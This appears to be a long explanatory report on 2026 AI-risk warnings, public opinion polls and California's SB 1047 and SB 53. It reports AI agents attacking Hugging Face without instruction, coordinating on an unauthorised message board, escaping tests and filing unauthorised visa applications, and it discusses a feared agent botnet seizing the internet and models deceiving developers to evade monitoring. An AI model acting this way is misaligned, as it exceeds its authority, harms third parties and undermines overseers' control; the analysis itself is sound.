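Jacob Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model. On 8 September he announced on X that he was leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

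His closest reference to infrastructure was a prediction, quoted by Fortune (2026), of "superhuman systems that can hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. Their targets could include a power grid or a bank, but he didn't describe an attack on either. His evidence was the progress he had watched and what colleagues told him. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he said that executives and senior researchers who spoke cautiously to the press expressed fear in private.

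The former Anthropic researcher's complaint about the AI companies was narrower than many summaries suggested. He thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, but he did not call it fake, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out.

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended (alignment science), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Joe Benton, another former member of Anthropic's safety staff, wrote on 11 September that humanity "may not survive this transition", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down* (2026).

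Coxon's post had over 115 million views by 9 September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and over 150 million when Fortune (2026) wrote about it the next day. The Straits Times reported more than 170 million for his posts by 14 September. If these counts are comparable, about two-thirds of the views came within roughly a day. But X counts a view each time a logged-in user sees a post, so one person can add several views. The counts show how widely the post circulated, but not how many people read or believed it.

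### Amodei's claim about the internet

Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm with similarly bad aims but greater abilities might be able to take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control. He thought this could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

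The Hugging Face break-in is reasonable evidence that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers did not intend. It is much weaker evidence that a swarm of agents could capture devices across the whole internet, which has billions of them running many kinds of software. Amodei called this "my worry" and gave no calculation of how many devices a swarm could capture, or how long it could keep them while engineers tried to remove it.

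Amodei's figure is at least 20 times the damage caused by NotPetya, which a White House estimate put at about $10 billion. NotPetya was a destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017 and crippled the shipping company Maersk. However, an attacker wouldn't need the entire internet to disrupt essential services. In October 2016 the Mirai botnet, a network of hundreds of thousands of hijacked cameras and other devices, flooded a company that helps browsers find websites with traffic. Twitter and many other sites were hard to reach for much of the day.

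Amodei's deadline falls between March and September 2027. He was forecasting what a swarm of agents might be able to do if safeguards did not keep up, so a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong. But independent testers could check the capability directly, for example by measuring how much of a large, varied simulated network a group of agents could seize and hold against defenders.

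### How a warning grows or fades as it spreads

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Roger Kasperson and colleagues tried to explain why some minor accidents cause great alarm while some serious dangers attract little attention. They compared news of a hazard to a signal that passes through stations, such as scientists, journalists, officials, campaigners and friends. Each station picks out some parts of the message, strengthens or weakens them, and passes them on.

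On their account, the reaction depends on how much information circulates, how dramatic it is, whether experts dispute it and what people infer from the event about the future. The reaction then has further effects, such as lost sales, lawsuits and new rules, which may cost more than the original accident. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 killed nobody at the time, but it did lasting damage to the American nuclear industry.

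The Hugging Face break-in fits this pattern. Amodei himself wrote that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. But METR's finding that hundreds of agents had taken part made it look like a preview of something worse. The first story also led to more coverage, as other developers disclosed their own breaches.

News outlets can also weaken a warning when they relay it. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* described the break-in as the misbehaviour of an agent in "a joint project between OpenAI and Hugging Face". Anyone who learned of it there would think that a partnership had gone slightly wrong, when in fact one company's agents had attacked another company.

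The theory describes reactions better than it predicts their size. The term "amplification" also implies that a reaction can be compared with the true size of the risk. That comparison is possible for car accidents, which have good statistics, but there is no agreed figure for the chance of an AI system disabling a power grid.

### How repetition makes a claim more believable

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how fears can spread through repetition, a process they called an availability cascade. People tend to judge a danger more likely when they can easily think of an example. When someone voices a fear, listeners who know little about the subject may take it as evidence and repeat it, which makes the danger easier for others to think of. Some people also join in because they want approval or are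 afraid to disagree.

If they are right, belief can grow quickly with no new evidence about the danger. Coxon's post looks like a good example. Fortune (2026) counted at least four occasions since 2023 when more senior people had said much the same thing, and concluded that the obvious changes were in the reach and the political setting.

Kuran and Sunstein's theory also allows for another interpretation of the events of September. If executives really did hide their fears to sound sensible, as Coxon claimed, his post may have made it easier for colleagues to say what they already thought. The public would then have learned something true about opinion inside the companies from the agreement that followed, but not whether that opinion was correct.

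#### How much a thousand signatures are worth

Agreement among many insiders is persuasive only if they reached their views at least partly independently. Suppose each of N people estimates a risk, and the errors in any two estimates have a correlation of r. Averaging all the estimates is then as reliable as averaging

N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

independent ones. For the 1,171 people who had signed the employees' letter, a correlation of 0.05 would reduce the number to about 20. At 0.3 it would be just over three.

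The signatories work for a handful of companies, use similar models and read one another's posts, so their mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Nobody has measured the correlation, and the signatories endorsed a statement rather than giving numerical estimates. They could still be right, but the thousandth signature adds very little to what an outsider could learn from the first hundred.

### What experiments and the timing suggest

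*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, reports three experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. Participants saw headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about its present harms or about its benefits. Headlines about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe, but did not make them less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. Throughout, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe.

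This supports what both theories claim, that coverage can raise concern even when the reader's own situation hasn't changed. It does not distinguish between the theories, because the researchers did not vary how often people saw the same claim or how many others seemed to believe it.

Older experiments by Mehdi Moussaïd and colleagues (2015) come closer. People passed information about a controversial antibacterial chemical along chains of ten. Facts were lost or distorted, and participants reshaped the message to fit what they already thought of the risk. Something similar may have happened to the 10% estimate in September. Veiga attributed a 10% estimate to Coxon, while The Straits Times attributed it to Hubinger, whose own post contains the figure.

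Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts (2006) let about 14,000 people listen to and download unknown songs, and showed some groups how often earlier listeners had downloaded each one. In those groups the hits were bigger, but it was harder to predict which songs would become hits. Warnings differ from songs, but X also displays view counts, so luck may explain part of the difference between Coxon and his predecessors.

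The order of events in 2026 offers some support for each theory. In 2023, well-known researchers and executives repeated warnings about extinction without a comparable break-in to point to, and the alarm did not last in the same way. In September 2026, attention jumped after a resignation, nearly two months after the break-in. Plausibly, the July attack made an old argument believable and repetition then spread it much further. But AI models had also improved greatly since 2023, and an election was approaching, so the timing alone can't show how much each factor contributed.

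### The charge that the warnings serve the companies

Washenko (2026), *OpenAI, Google and dozens of other companies publish open letter*, published in Engadget, compared the August letter to a fear-mongering commercial for AI protection. Some signatories sell such protection, and AI companies stand to gain if every hospital and water utility decides it needs their models for defence. But the signatories also include likely buyers, such as General Motors and Nationwide Building Society, which have less reason to invent a need for it.

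The accusation against Anthropic concerns its planned stock market listing. Outlook India reported that the company had confidentially filed draft papers for the listing before Amodei's essay. Warning that its product may soon be able to seize the internet is unlikely to reassure investors, but it also signals that the product is extraordinarily powerful.

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, makes a more careful argument in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry regulate itself and points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. If every company slows down together, the leader stays in front. Amodei came close to saying so himself when he wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial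 advantage".

The Global Times called the essay an attempt to restrain Chinese AI and preserve American dominance, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The newspaper speaks for the Chinese state, so it has an interest too. But its complaint has some basis, since Amodei wants democracies to keep as large a lead in AI as possible.

Others doubt the predictions themselves. The computer scientist Cal Newport recalled a former OpenAI engineer who was certain in 2023 that runaway self-improvement was months away. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport wrote that he found the public agreement of Anthropic's own staff more shocking than the resignation. As his title suggests, anyone who takes Hubinger's estimate literally has to ask why a company should be free to impose such a risk on everyone else. Analysts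 interviewed by ABC News complained that warnings of an attack on society are usually vague hypotheticals. That is a fair criticism of Coxon's post and, to a lesser extent, of Amodei's essay, which gives a mechanism and a date.

### What insiders know and what they gave up

Insiders see new models before anyone else. Amodei's company can test a model months before the public hears of it, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face before outsiders could study the models involved. Insiders are therefore worth listening to on what AI can do. They have less authority on how quickly a bank could restore its records or whether a grid operator could isolate a damaged substation, because those questions depend on knowledge that AI researchers usually don't have.

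Some insiders also gave up jobs or shares to speak out. Coxon left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, and told Axios, "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation". His resignation is therefore hard to explain as a way to make money from the listing. Benton also gave up his job. These sacrifices are strong evidence that the two were sincere, but not that they were right about the size of the risk.

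It is less clear how consistently Anthropic as a company puts principle before commercial gain. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that it had often given up revenue or a large part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz, who is more worried about AI than most critics, accepted this only in part. He replied in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances leave it no choice.

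Outsiders can judge the evidence without settling anyone's motives. Hugging Face's disclosure, METR's investigation and AISI's hacking tests support the claim that AI agents can carry out serious attacks without being told to, but not the forecast that agents will be able to seize the whole internet by September 2027, which still rests mostly on Amodei's judgement. He has offered outside evaluators desks, access badges and company laptops at Anthropic. Their findings could make his judgement easier to check if the evaluators are free to publish results that embarrass the company.

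## What surveys show, and what they leave out

In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that ended on 20 September 2026, 69% of US adults said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. To find out whether the September warnings made people more afraid, pollsters would have to ask similar people the same question before and after, which they have rarely done.

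Americans have become more negative about AI since 2025, but the evidence that they grew more negative still during 2026 is weak. Pollsters have hardly ever asked whether people expect AI to cut off their electricity or crash the stock market.

### Why the wording has to match

In a September Ipsos poll for Reuters, 39% of adults said AI was having a negative effect on society. A month later, 57% said AI was bad for society in another Ipsos poll, conducted for ABC News and The Washington Post and described in ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Much of the 18-point difference probably comes from how many people gave a definite answer. About half of the Reuters sample weren't sure or didn't answer, while nearly everyone in the ABC poll chose a side, with 42% saying AI was good for society.

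Questions about human survival vary even more. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity’s future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported that in May 2023, 61% of Americans believed AI could threaten civilisation. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that in September 2026, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In October, 33% told ABC's pollsters that there was a high risk of human extinction. The same person could think extinction possible and worry about it without rating the risk as high, so these figures don't show that fear rose and then fell.

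Polls are comparable only if their respondents match as well as their wording. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 59% of respondents to a Fox News poll in January 2026 thought AI was moving too quickly. In October, 64% of US adults told AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, that it was developing too fast. Draeger describes the Fox respondents as voters, who tend to be older than other adults, so the five-point difference could come from who answered.

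### The three-point rise in September

Reuters/Ipsos began asking about AI's effect on society in March 2026. The share of adults who called the effect negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest so far. The question was the same both times, so the figures are comparable, but the rise may be due to chance.

If Ipsos had happened to reach other people, each result would have been slightly different. Pollsters express this as a 95% margin of error, the range within which about 95 of every 100 such polls would come to the true figure. A difference between two polls contains the chance errors of both, so its margin is wider than either poll's own. For shares p₁ and p₂ in samples of n₁ and n₂ people, the margin is

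1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂).

Ipsos interviewed 1,277 adults in September. If the August sample was the same size, the margin is

1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/1,277 + 0.39 × 0.61/1,277) ≈ 0.0375,

or about 3.75 points. The true change could therefore be anything from a fall of almost 1 point to a rise of almost 7. If opinion hadn't moved at all, two polls of this size would still differ by at least three points about 12% of the time.

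Reuters' article doesn't give the August sample size, but it was probably similar to those of other monthly polls, for which Ipsos (2026) interviewed 1,271 adults in May and 1,262 in June. Reuters and Ipsos also run larger polls, such as one of 4,531 adults on AI and jobs in June, which The Star's *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported. If the August poll had been that large, the margin of error would shrink to about 3.0 points, roughly the size of the rise, so the sample size makes little difference to the conclusion.

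The formula also makes the survey look slightly more precise than it is. It assumes a simple random sample, but pollsters give some answers more weight than others to make the sample resemble the population, and this usually reduces precision. Rounding matters too, because figures published as 36% and 39% could be two to four points apart before rounding.

September's figure was the highest since March, which isn't very surprising. If Ipsos asked the question every month, it took seven readings, and the last would be the highest about one time in seven even if opinion hadn't changed. Opinion may well have hardened in September, but these two polls are too small to show it.

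### Other questions that pollsters have repeated

*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, provides the best evidence on how opinion changed within 2026. Researchers interviewed 1,330 adults in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. Because 1,241 people took part both times, the researchers could check whether individuals had changed their minds. They also published margins of error for every change, including the effect of weighting.

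Since 2023, Fox News has asked voters how concerned they are about AI. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) repeats a question from 2025 about whether AI will do more to help or hurt society. Gallup (2026) has worked with Bentley University to ask about AI's harms and benefits each year. Quinnipiac asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives.

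| Pollster | Answer counted | Readings | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | AI's effect on society is negative | 36% in August 2026, 39% in September | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% in February–March 2026, 39.5% in June–July | No |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 65.4% in February–March 2026, 67.9% in June–July | No |
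| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% in February–March 2026, 60.6% in June–July | Yes |
| Fox News | Concerned about AI | 56% in 2023, 63% in December 2025, 66% in March 2026 | Yes since 2023, no since December |
| AP-NORC | AI will do more to hurt society | 44% in 2025, 52% in 2026 | Yes, if the samples were similar |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 | Yes since 2025, no since 2023 |
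| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 53% in September 2026 | No, "little changed" since March |

The eight-point rise in the AP-NORC poll is fairly convincing. The poll interviewed 1,036 adults between 29 July and 10 August, with a margin of error of 4.1 points. If the 2025 poll was about as precise, the margin on the difference is 4.1 × √2, or 5.8 points, which is smaller than the rise. The share who thought AI would do more to help also fell by eight points. The interviews began soon after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, but a comparison with the previous year can't show whether people changed their minds then or months earlier.

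The trend in Gallup's figures depends on the starting year, so campaigners and AI companies can accurately cite them for opposing claims. The share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good rose by eight points in a year but is no higher than in 2023. According to Gallup, attitudes improved for two years and then cooled, especially among young adults.

Concern about AI jumped between 2021 and 2023. Pew Research Center found that 37% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021, compared with 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2025. ChatGPT came out between the first two surveys, in November 2022. In 2023, Reuters and Ipsos found that 68% of adults were concerned about the growing use of AI. A similar but not identical survey in June 2026 found that 73% were, according to Konduparty in The American Bazaar.

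Quinnipiac's two polls come closest to a before-and-after test of the summer's events. The break-ins, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation all happened between them, yet the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed. The question was about their daily lives, though, and someone who had just become afraid of a botnet seizing the internet might still find AI useful for writing emails.

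A question about losing control would be a better test, but the two available polls aren't closely comparable. Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025) found that 67% of adults in August 2025 said AI would have unpredictable consequences that people would ultimately be unable to control. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of 30 September to 5 October 2026, 62% of voters thought AI could get out of control. Because the first figure covers all adults and the second only voters, the lower number isn't good evidence that fear fell, but the polls don't suggest a rise either.

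The repeated questions suggest that general pessimism rose between 2025 and 2026, though in some pollsters' results it only returned to its 2023 level. They don't show that the break-ins or the warnings caused a surge of fear. A modest surge could still have occurred, since most polls of this size would miss a change of two or three points.

#### After the outages

None of these polls can show how the November outages affected opinion. Voters answered the exit polls by 3 November, nine days before Microsoft's email failed. Chapman University's annual survey of Americans' fears appeared in November, but its interviews took place in April.

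Instead, there are anecdotes about panic buying. In *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*, Al-Aqidi adds one from a survival shop in Los Angeles and argues that distrust of the federal government made a much wider breakdown seem plausible. She cites a 2024 Pew poll in which 59% of Americans trusted Washington to do what is right only some of the time and another 17% never did. This distrust may well explain why official denials failed to calm people, but worried customers in one shop don't show how many other people were unconcerned.

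### What Americans said in the autumn of 2026

A single poll can show how common a view is, but not a trend. In the October AP-NORC poll, 27% of adults thought the speed of AI development was about right and only 8% thought it too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to make sure AI stays under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Nearly the same share wanted the government to protect the country's workers.

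CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (18 September 2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned respondents more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so. Few other polls separate these two fears. The national security professionals in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey also ranked misuse higher.

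Still, a large share of adults, a third, are more afraid of autonomous agents than of criminals and hostile governments. The timing may partly explain this, since Quinnipiac published the poll on 30 September, after two months of news about AI agents escaping from tests.

People are gloomier about AI's effect on society than about its effect on themselves. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Fox News found in March that 69% of employed voters were not concerned about losing their job in the next five years, though 59% of voters expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it created. Many people's worry about society must therefore come from something other than their own experience, such as the news.

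People who use AI most are the least pessimistic about it. In June and July, 54% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month expected it to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, according to Annenberg. People who dislike or distrust AI are less likely to use it, so this difference doesn't prove that using AI makes people less afraid.

Democrats and Republicans differ on AI, but less than on many other American issues. About three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, and 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from AI.

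#### What people want done

Most people wanted to slow AI development rather than end it. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing it would be a good thing, 13% said it would be a bad thing, and nearly a third took no position. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47% wanted companies to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. And 86% supported requiring companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

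These answers are a better guide to what people would accept than to what they would actively campaign for. Only a few of the questions mention any downside, and "independent safety standards" sounds sensible to almost anyone. Supporters might reconsider if the standards meant higher prices or a weaker position against China. But when Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose between safe development and staying ahead of the rest of the world, 73% chose safety and 23% staying ahead.

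Few people wanted state governments to lead on regulating AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 15% did, while 52% wanted the federal government to lead and 33% weren't sure.

### How rarely pollsters ask about infrastructure or markets

Annenberg's researchers asked about AI's likely impact on 13 areas, from medical research to children's safety online. The list includes household utility costs and the economy, but not the power supply, transport, banks or financial markets. Most other pollsters' lists have the same gap, so anyone who wants to know how many people fear an AI-caused blackout has to infer it from questions about other topics.

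The Harris Poll surveyed US residents about infrastructure for MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. According to MITRE's *Public Perceptions on Securing Critical Infrastructure*, 81% were worried about the security of critical infrastructure and 78% were concerned about cyberattacks on it. About three-quarters thought each major sector was vulnerable, with slightly more saying so of communications than of energy or financial services. Just over half (51%) weren't confident that the country was prepared to recover from an attack.

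None of these findings mentions AI. People named cyberattacks, terrorism and ageing equipment as the greatest risks, and MITRE's technology chief linked their worry to Chinese hackers. MITRE's summary gives no fieldwork date, so the figures can't serve as a baseline for 2026, but they suggest that Americans could be very worried about power and water without thinking about AI.

Differences by age also suggest that general worry about AI is separate from worry about infrastructure. People under 30 are more likely than older adults to call AI bad for society (65% in the ABC poll), but in MITRE's poll the youngest adults were much less worried about infrastructure than any other age group.

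The closest survey question to AI attacking infrastructure is in the ABC poll, where 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems. That was the highest figure for any risk on the list, ahead of the loss of many jobs (65%). It fits the news that summer, when AI agents had hacked companies. But a secure system could be a hospital's records or a film studio's email, and the question doesn't specify whether a person told the AI to hack it.

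Gallup's 2025 question about foreign governments attacking with AI didn't name a target either. Vigers and Lall report in *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts* that 43% thought such an attack very likely within 20 years, and another 44% thought it somewhat likely. Twenty years is long enough that a fairly calm person could give either answer.

In a Politico poll that Draeger described in February 2026, 24% named the risk of electricity blackouts as their top concern, compared with 29% for higher electricity costs and 21% for job losses. The poll was about data centres and their use of power, so those who chose blackouts were presumably worried that AI would overload the grid, not that it would hack it. Building a new power station might reduce that risk, but a kill switch for dangerous AI models would not.

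#### The economy is not the stock market

In an Economist/YouGov poll described by Draeger, 45% expected AI to have a negative effect on the economy and 17% a positive one. In Chapman University's survey of 1,221 adults, 49.7% were afraid or very afraid of AI harming the economy, which ranked seventh among all their fears, according to Stoxos' *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* (2026). AI harming politics ranked third, at 51.9%, behind corrupt officials and a new world war.

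Most people probably take "the economy" to mean jobs and prices. Draeger attributes the pessimism in the Economist/YouGov poll mainly to jobs, since 63% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. An economist at Chapman said the fears in its survey went beyond automation and job losses, but the question didn't measure how far. None of these polls asked about a crash in AI shares, a run on a bank or trading programs that all sell at once. Surveys regularly ask finance professionals about such events, but apparently not ordinary savers, who would also lose money.

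Pollsters could fix this fairly cheaply by naming both the cause and the harm. They could randomly divide respondents into four groups and ask one group how worried they are that, in the next year, their area will lose electricity for more than a day because an AI system acted without instructions. Each of the other groups would get the same question with a different cause, either hackers using AI, a faulty software update or a power shortage. If all four groups were equally worried, the fear would be of blackouts in general and would have little to do with AI. Asking again after six months would show whether the fear was growing.

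### How much the issue mattered to voters

People can worry about an issue without basing their vote on it. Political scientists call the weight people give an issue its salience, and measures of it varied widely in the November midterm elections. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compared several of these measures.

In NBC's exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (23% crucial, 33% major). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. The two networks have shared exit polls in past elections, so both figures may come from the same interviews.

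In the same NBC poll, more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but far more said so of other issues: 90% for government corruption, 89% for the cost of living, 74% for the war in Iran and 73% for immigration enforcement. Voters could name as many factors as they liked, and most evidently named several.

Few voters named AI or data centres when they had to choose one issue. In a TrueDot.ai survey of 1,952 registered voters on 29 October, 3% said data centres were the most important issue in their vote, which ranked them 14th of 15. After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that 1% said AI drove their vote, the lowest share for any option (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But these figures leave out voters who care a lot about AI and slightly more about something else, such as grocery prices, so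 they understate concern about as badly as the 56% may overstate it.

OpenAI, which builds data centres, paid for the TrueDot survey and benefits from a low number, but the survey included a useful experiment. TrueDot asked a random half of its sample how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and put the follow-up question only to people who said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence.

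With about 976 people in each half of the sample, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.3 points, so a gap of 24 points is too large to be explained by chance. Asking people how much something mattered implies that it did, and many will agree to be polite. NBC's question has a similar form, which is a reason to treat its 56% as a high estimate.

The same voters who hardly mentioned AI as a reason for their vote were willing to see the industry punished. Mills reported that when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. They probably disliked the AI industry but had more urgent reasons to choose a candidate.

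#### Why a question about "AI and data centres" cannot measure fear of runaway AI

The 56% who called "AI and data centres" a major factor in their vote could include a voter who expects a data centre to raise her electricity bill, another who fears that AI will escape human control, and a third who favours data centres for the construction jobs. The figure doesn't show how many of the 56% fear runaway AI, which could be a handful or nearly all.

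Surveys that ask for reasons suggest that fear of AI disrupting infrastructure and financial markets explains only a small part of the opposition to data centres. In an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed having one in their community. When opponents explained why in their own words, 28% cited environmental reasons such as water use, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility costs, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI and its industry. In the TrueDot survey, higher electricity bills were the leading worry about data centres, at 23%, with "AI harms" and strain on the power grid at 15% each.

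Even those smaller figures include more than loss of control. "AI harms" could mean unemployment, fake videos or children's use of chatbots, and distrust of the industry could come from a dislike of billionaires. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said that voters weren't very angry about any one thing AI was doing, but felt that the world was "spinning faster" and slipping out of their control.

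Annenberg's researchers asked about AI and data centres separately. Between the spring and the summer, opposition to local data centres rose by nearly 12 points, while the share expecting AI to harm the country fell slightly, possibly by chance. A pollster who had combined the two questions might have reported a surge of fear about AI, even though only opposition to local data centres had grown.

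## What governors and state legislatures have demanded and enacted

Few Americans want state governments to lead on regulating AI, but states have led anyway because no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents. By November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California was proposing much of what he had vetoed two years earlier, plus some powers the vetoed bill did not contain.

### The bill Newsom vetoed

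Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) to regulate the largest AI models. Under the text published by the California Legislature, developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut a model down completely before they began training it. The bill would also have required outside audits and given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

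SB 1047 was meant to prevent "critical harms," including a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered attacks that a model carried out and attacks for which a model gave a person precise instructions. It also required developers to consider whether shutting down a model would disrupt critical infrastructure.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after several of the largest AI developers opposed it. CalMatters reported that he agreed California could not wait for a catastrophe, but thought the bill might hold back innovation at large companies. He also argued that a law covering only the biggest models could give people a false sense of security, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

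Around the same time, California's governor signed a lesser-known law requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess the threats AI posed to critical infrastructure. The office had started with energy companies and planned to move on to water and communications, according to the Governor of California (2024). These assessments can help a utility defend against any attacker, but they place no duty on AI developers.

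Newsom then asked a group of academics what kind of AI law would work. In June 2025, they reported that AI models had advanced rapidly since the veto and argued for targeted regulation, according to Time's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*. One of the group's leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later became Anthropic's chief global affairs officer.

### What SB 53 requires

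Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any developer above the $500 million threshold.

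The duty to report incidents applies more widely, to anyone who trains a frontier model, which SB 53 defines as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which also takes reports from the public, according to the Governor of California (2025). The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so the state could know about a serious incident for months before voters did. The office must publish anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2027.

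#### Catastrophic risk

The California Legislature's *SB 53* sets the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property", from a single incident. CalMatters instead describes it as 50 or more deaths, and a committee analysis by the California Assembly (2025) as more than 50 deaths.

The harm alone is not enough. The risk must be foreseeable, the developer's work on the model must contribute materially to the harm, and the model must do one of three things:

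- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evade the control of its developer or user

Under this wording, even a very destructive attack on a power company might fall outside the definition if a criminal closely supervised the model carrying it out, because the model would be neither acting without human oversight nor evading its user's control. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack if the model had supplied precise instructions. SB 53 therefore addresses the fear of AI acting on its own better than the more common fear of people using AI to carry out attacks.

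#### Critical safety incidents in two cases

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". The table applies each kind to two imagined cases in which an AI agent acts without authorisation. In one, it enters a company's servers and injures nobody. In the other, it causes a regional blackout. A model's "weights" are the numbers set during its training, and anyone who has them can run the model.

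| Kind of incident in SB 53 | Servers entered, nobody injured | Regional blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals the weights without permission, resulting in death or bodily injury | No | Only if this led to the blackout and someone was hurt |
| A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm | No, unless property losses exceed $1 billion | Depends on the number of people hurt and how losses are counted |
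| Loss of control causes death or bodily injury | No | Yes, if the blackout injured even one person |
| The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Unclear | Unclear |

The developer in the server case would probably not have to report anything. Only the provision on deception could apply, since it does not require an injury, but the model would have to deceive its own developer, not just the company it broke into. The provision also excludes tests designed to produce such deception, and SB 53 doesn't specify how large an increase in risk is "material".

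The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard this provision is to apply. OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, but they may have been coordinating rather than deceiving OpenAI. The evaluation tested hacking ability, so it was not obviously designed to make agents deceive their developer. California's report lists the break-in among events that the law did not oblige companies to report, according to La Nación's *¿Newsom 2028?*. The report also lists 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents sent to the US State Department's website in May and August.

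In the blackout case, the developer would have to report if loss of control caused even one injury. A large blackout is quite likely to hurt someone, for example in a crash at a junction with dead traffic lights. But a developer might argue that the driver caused the crash, and SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control" or specify how direct the cause must be.

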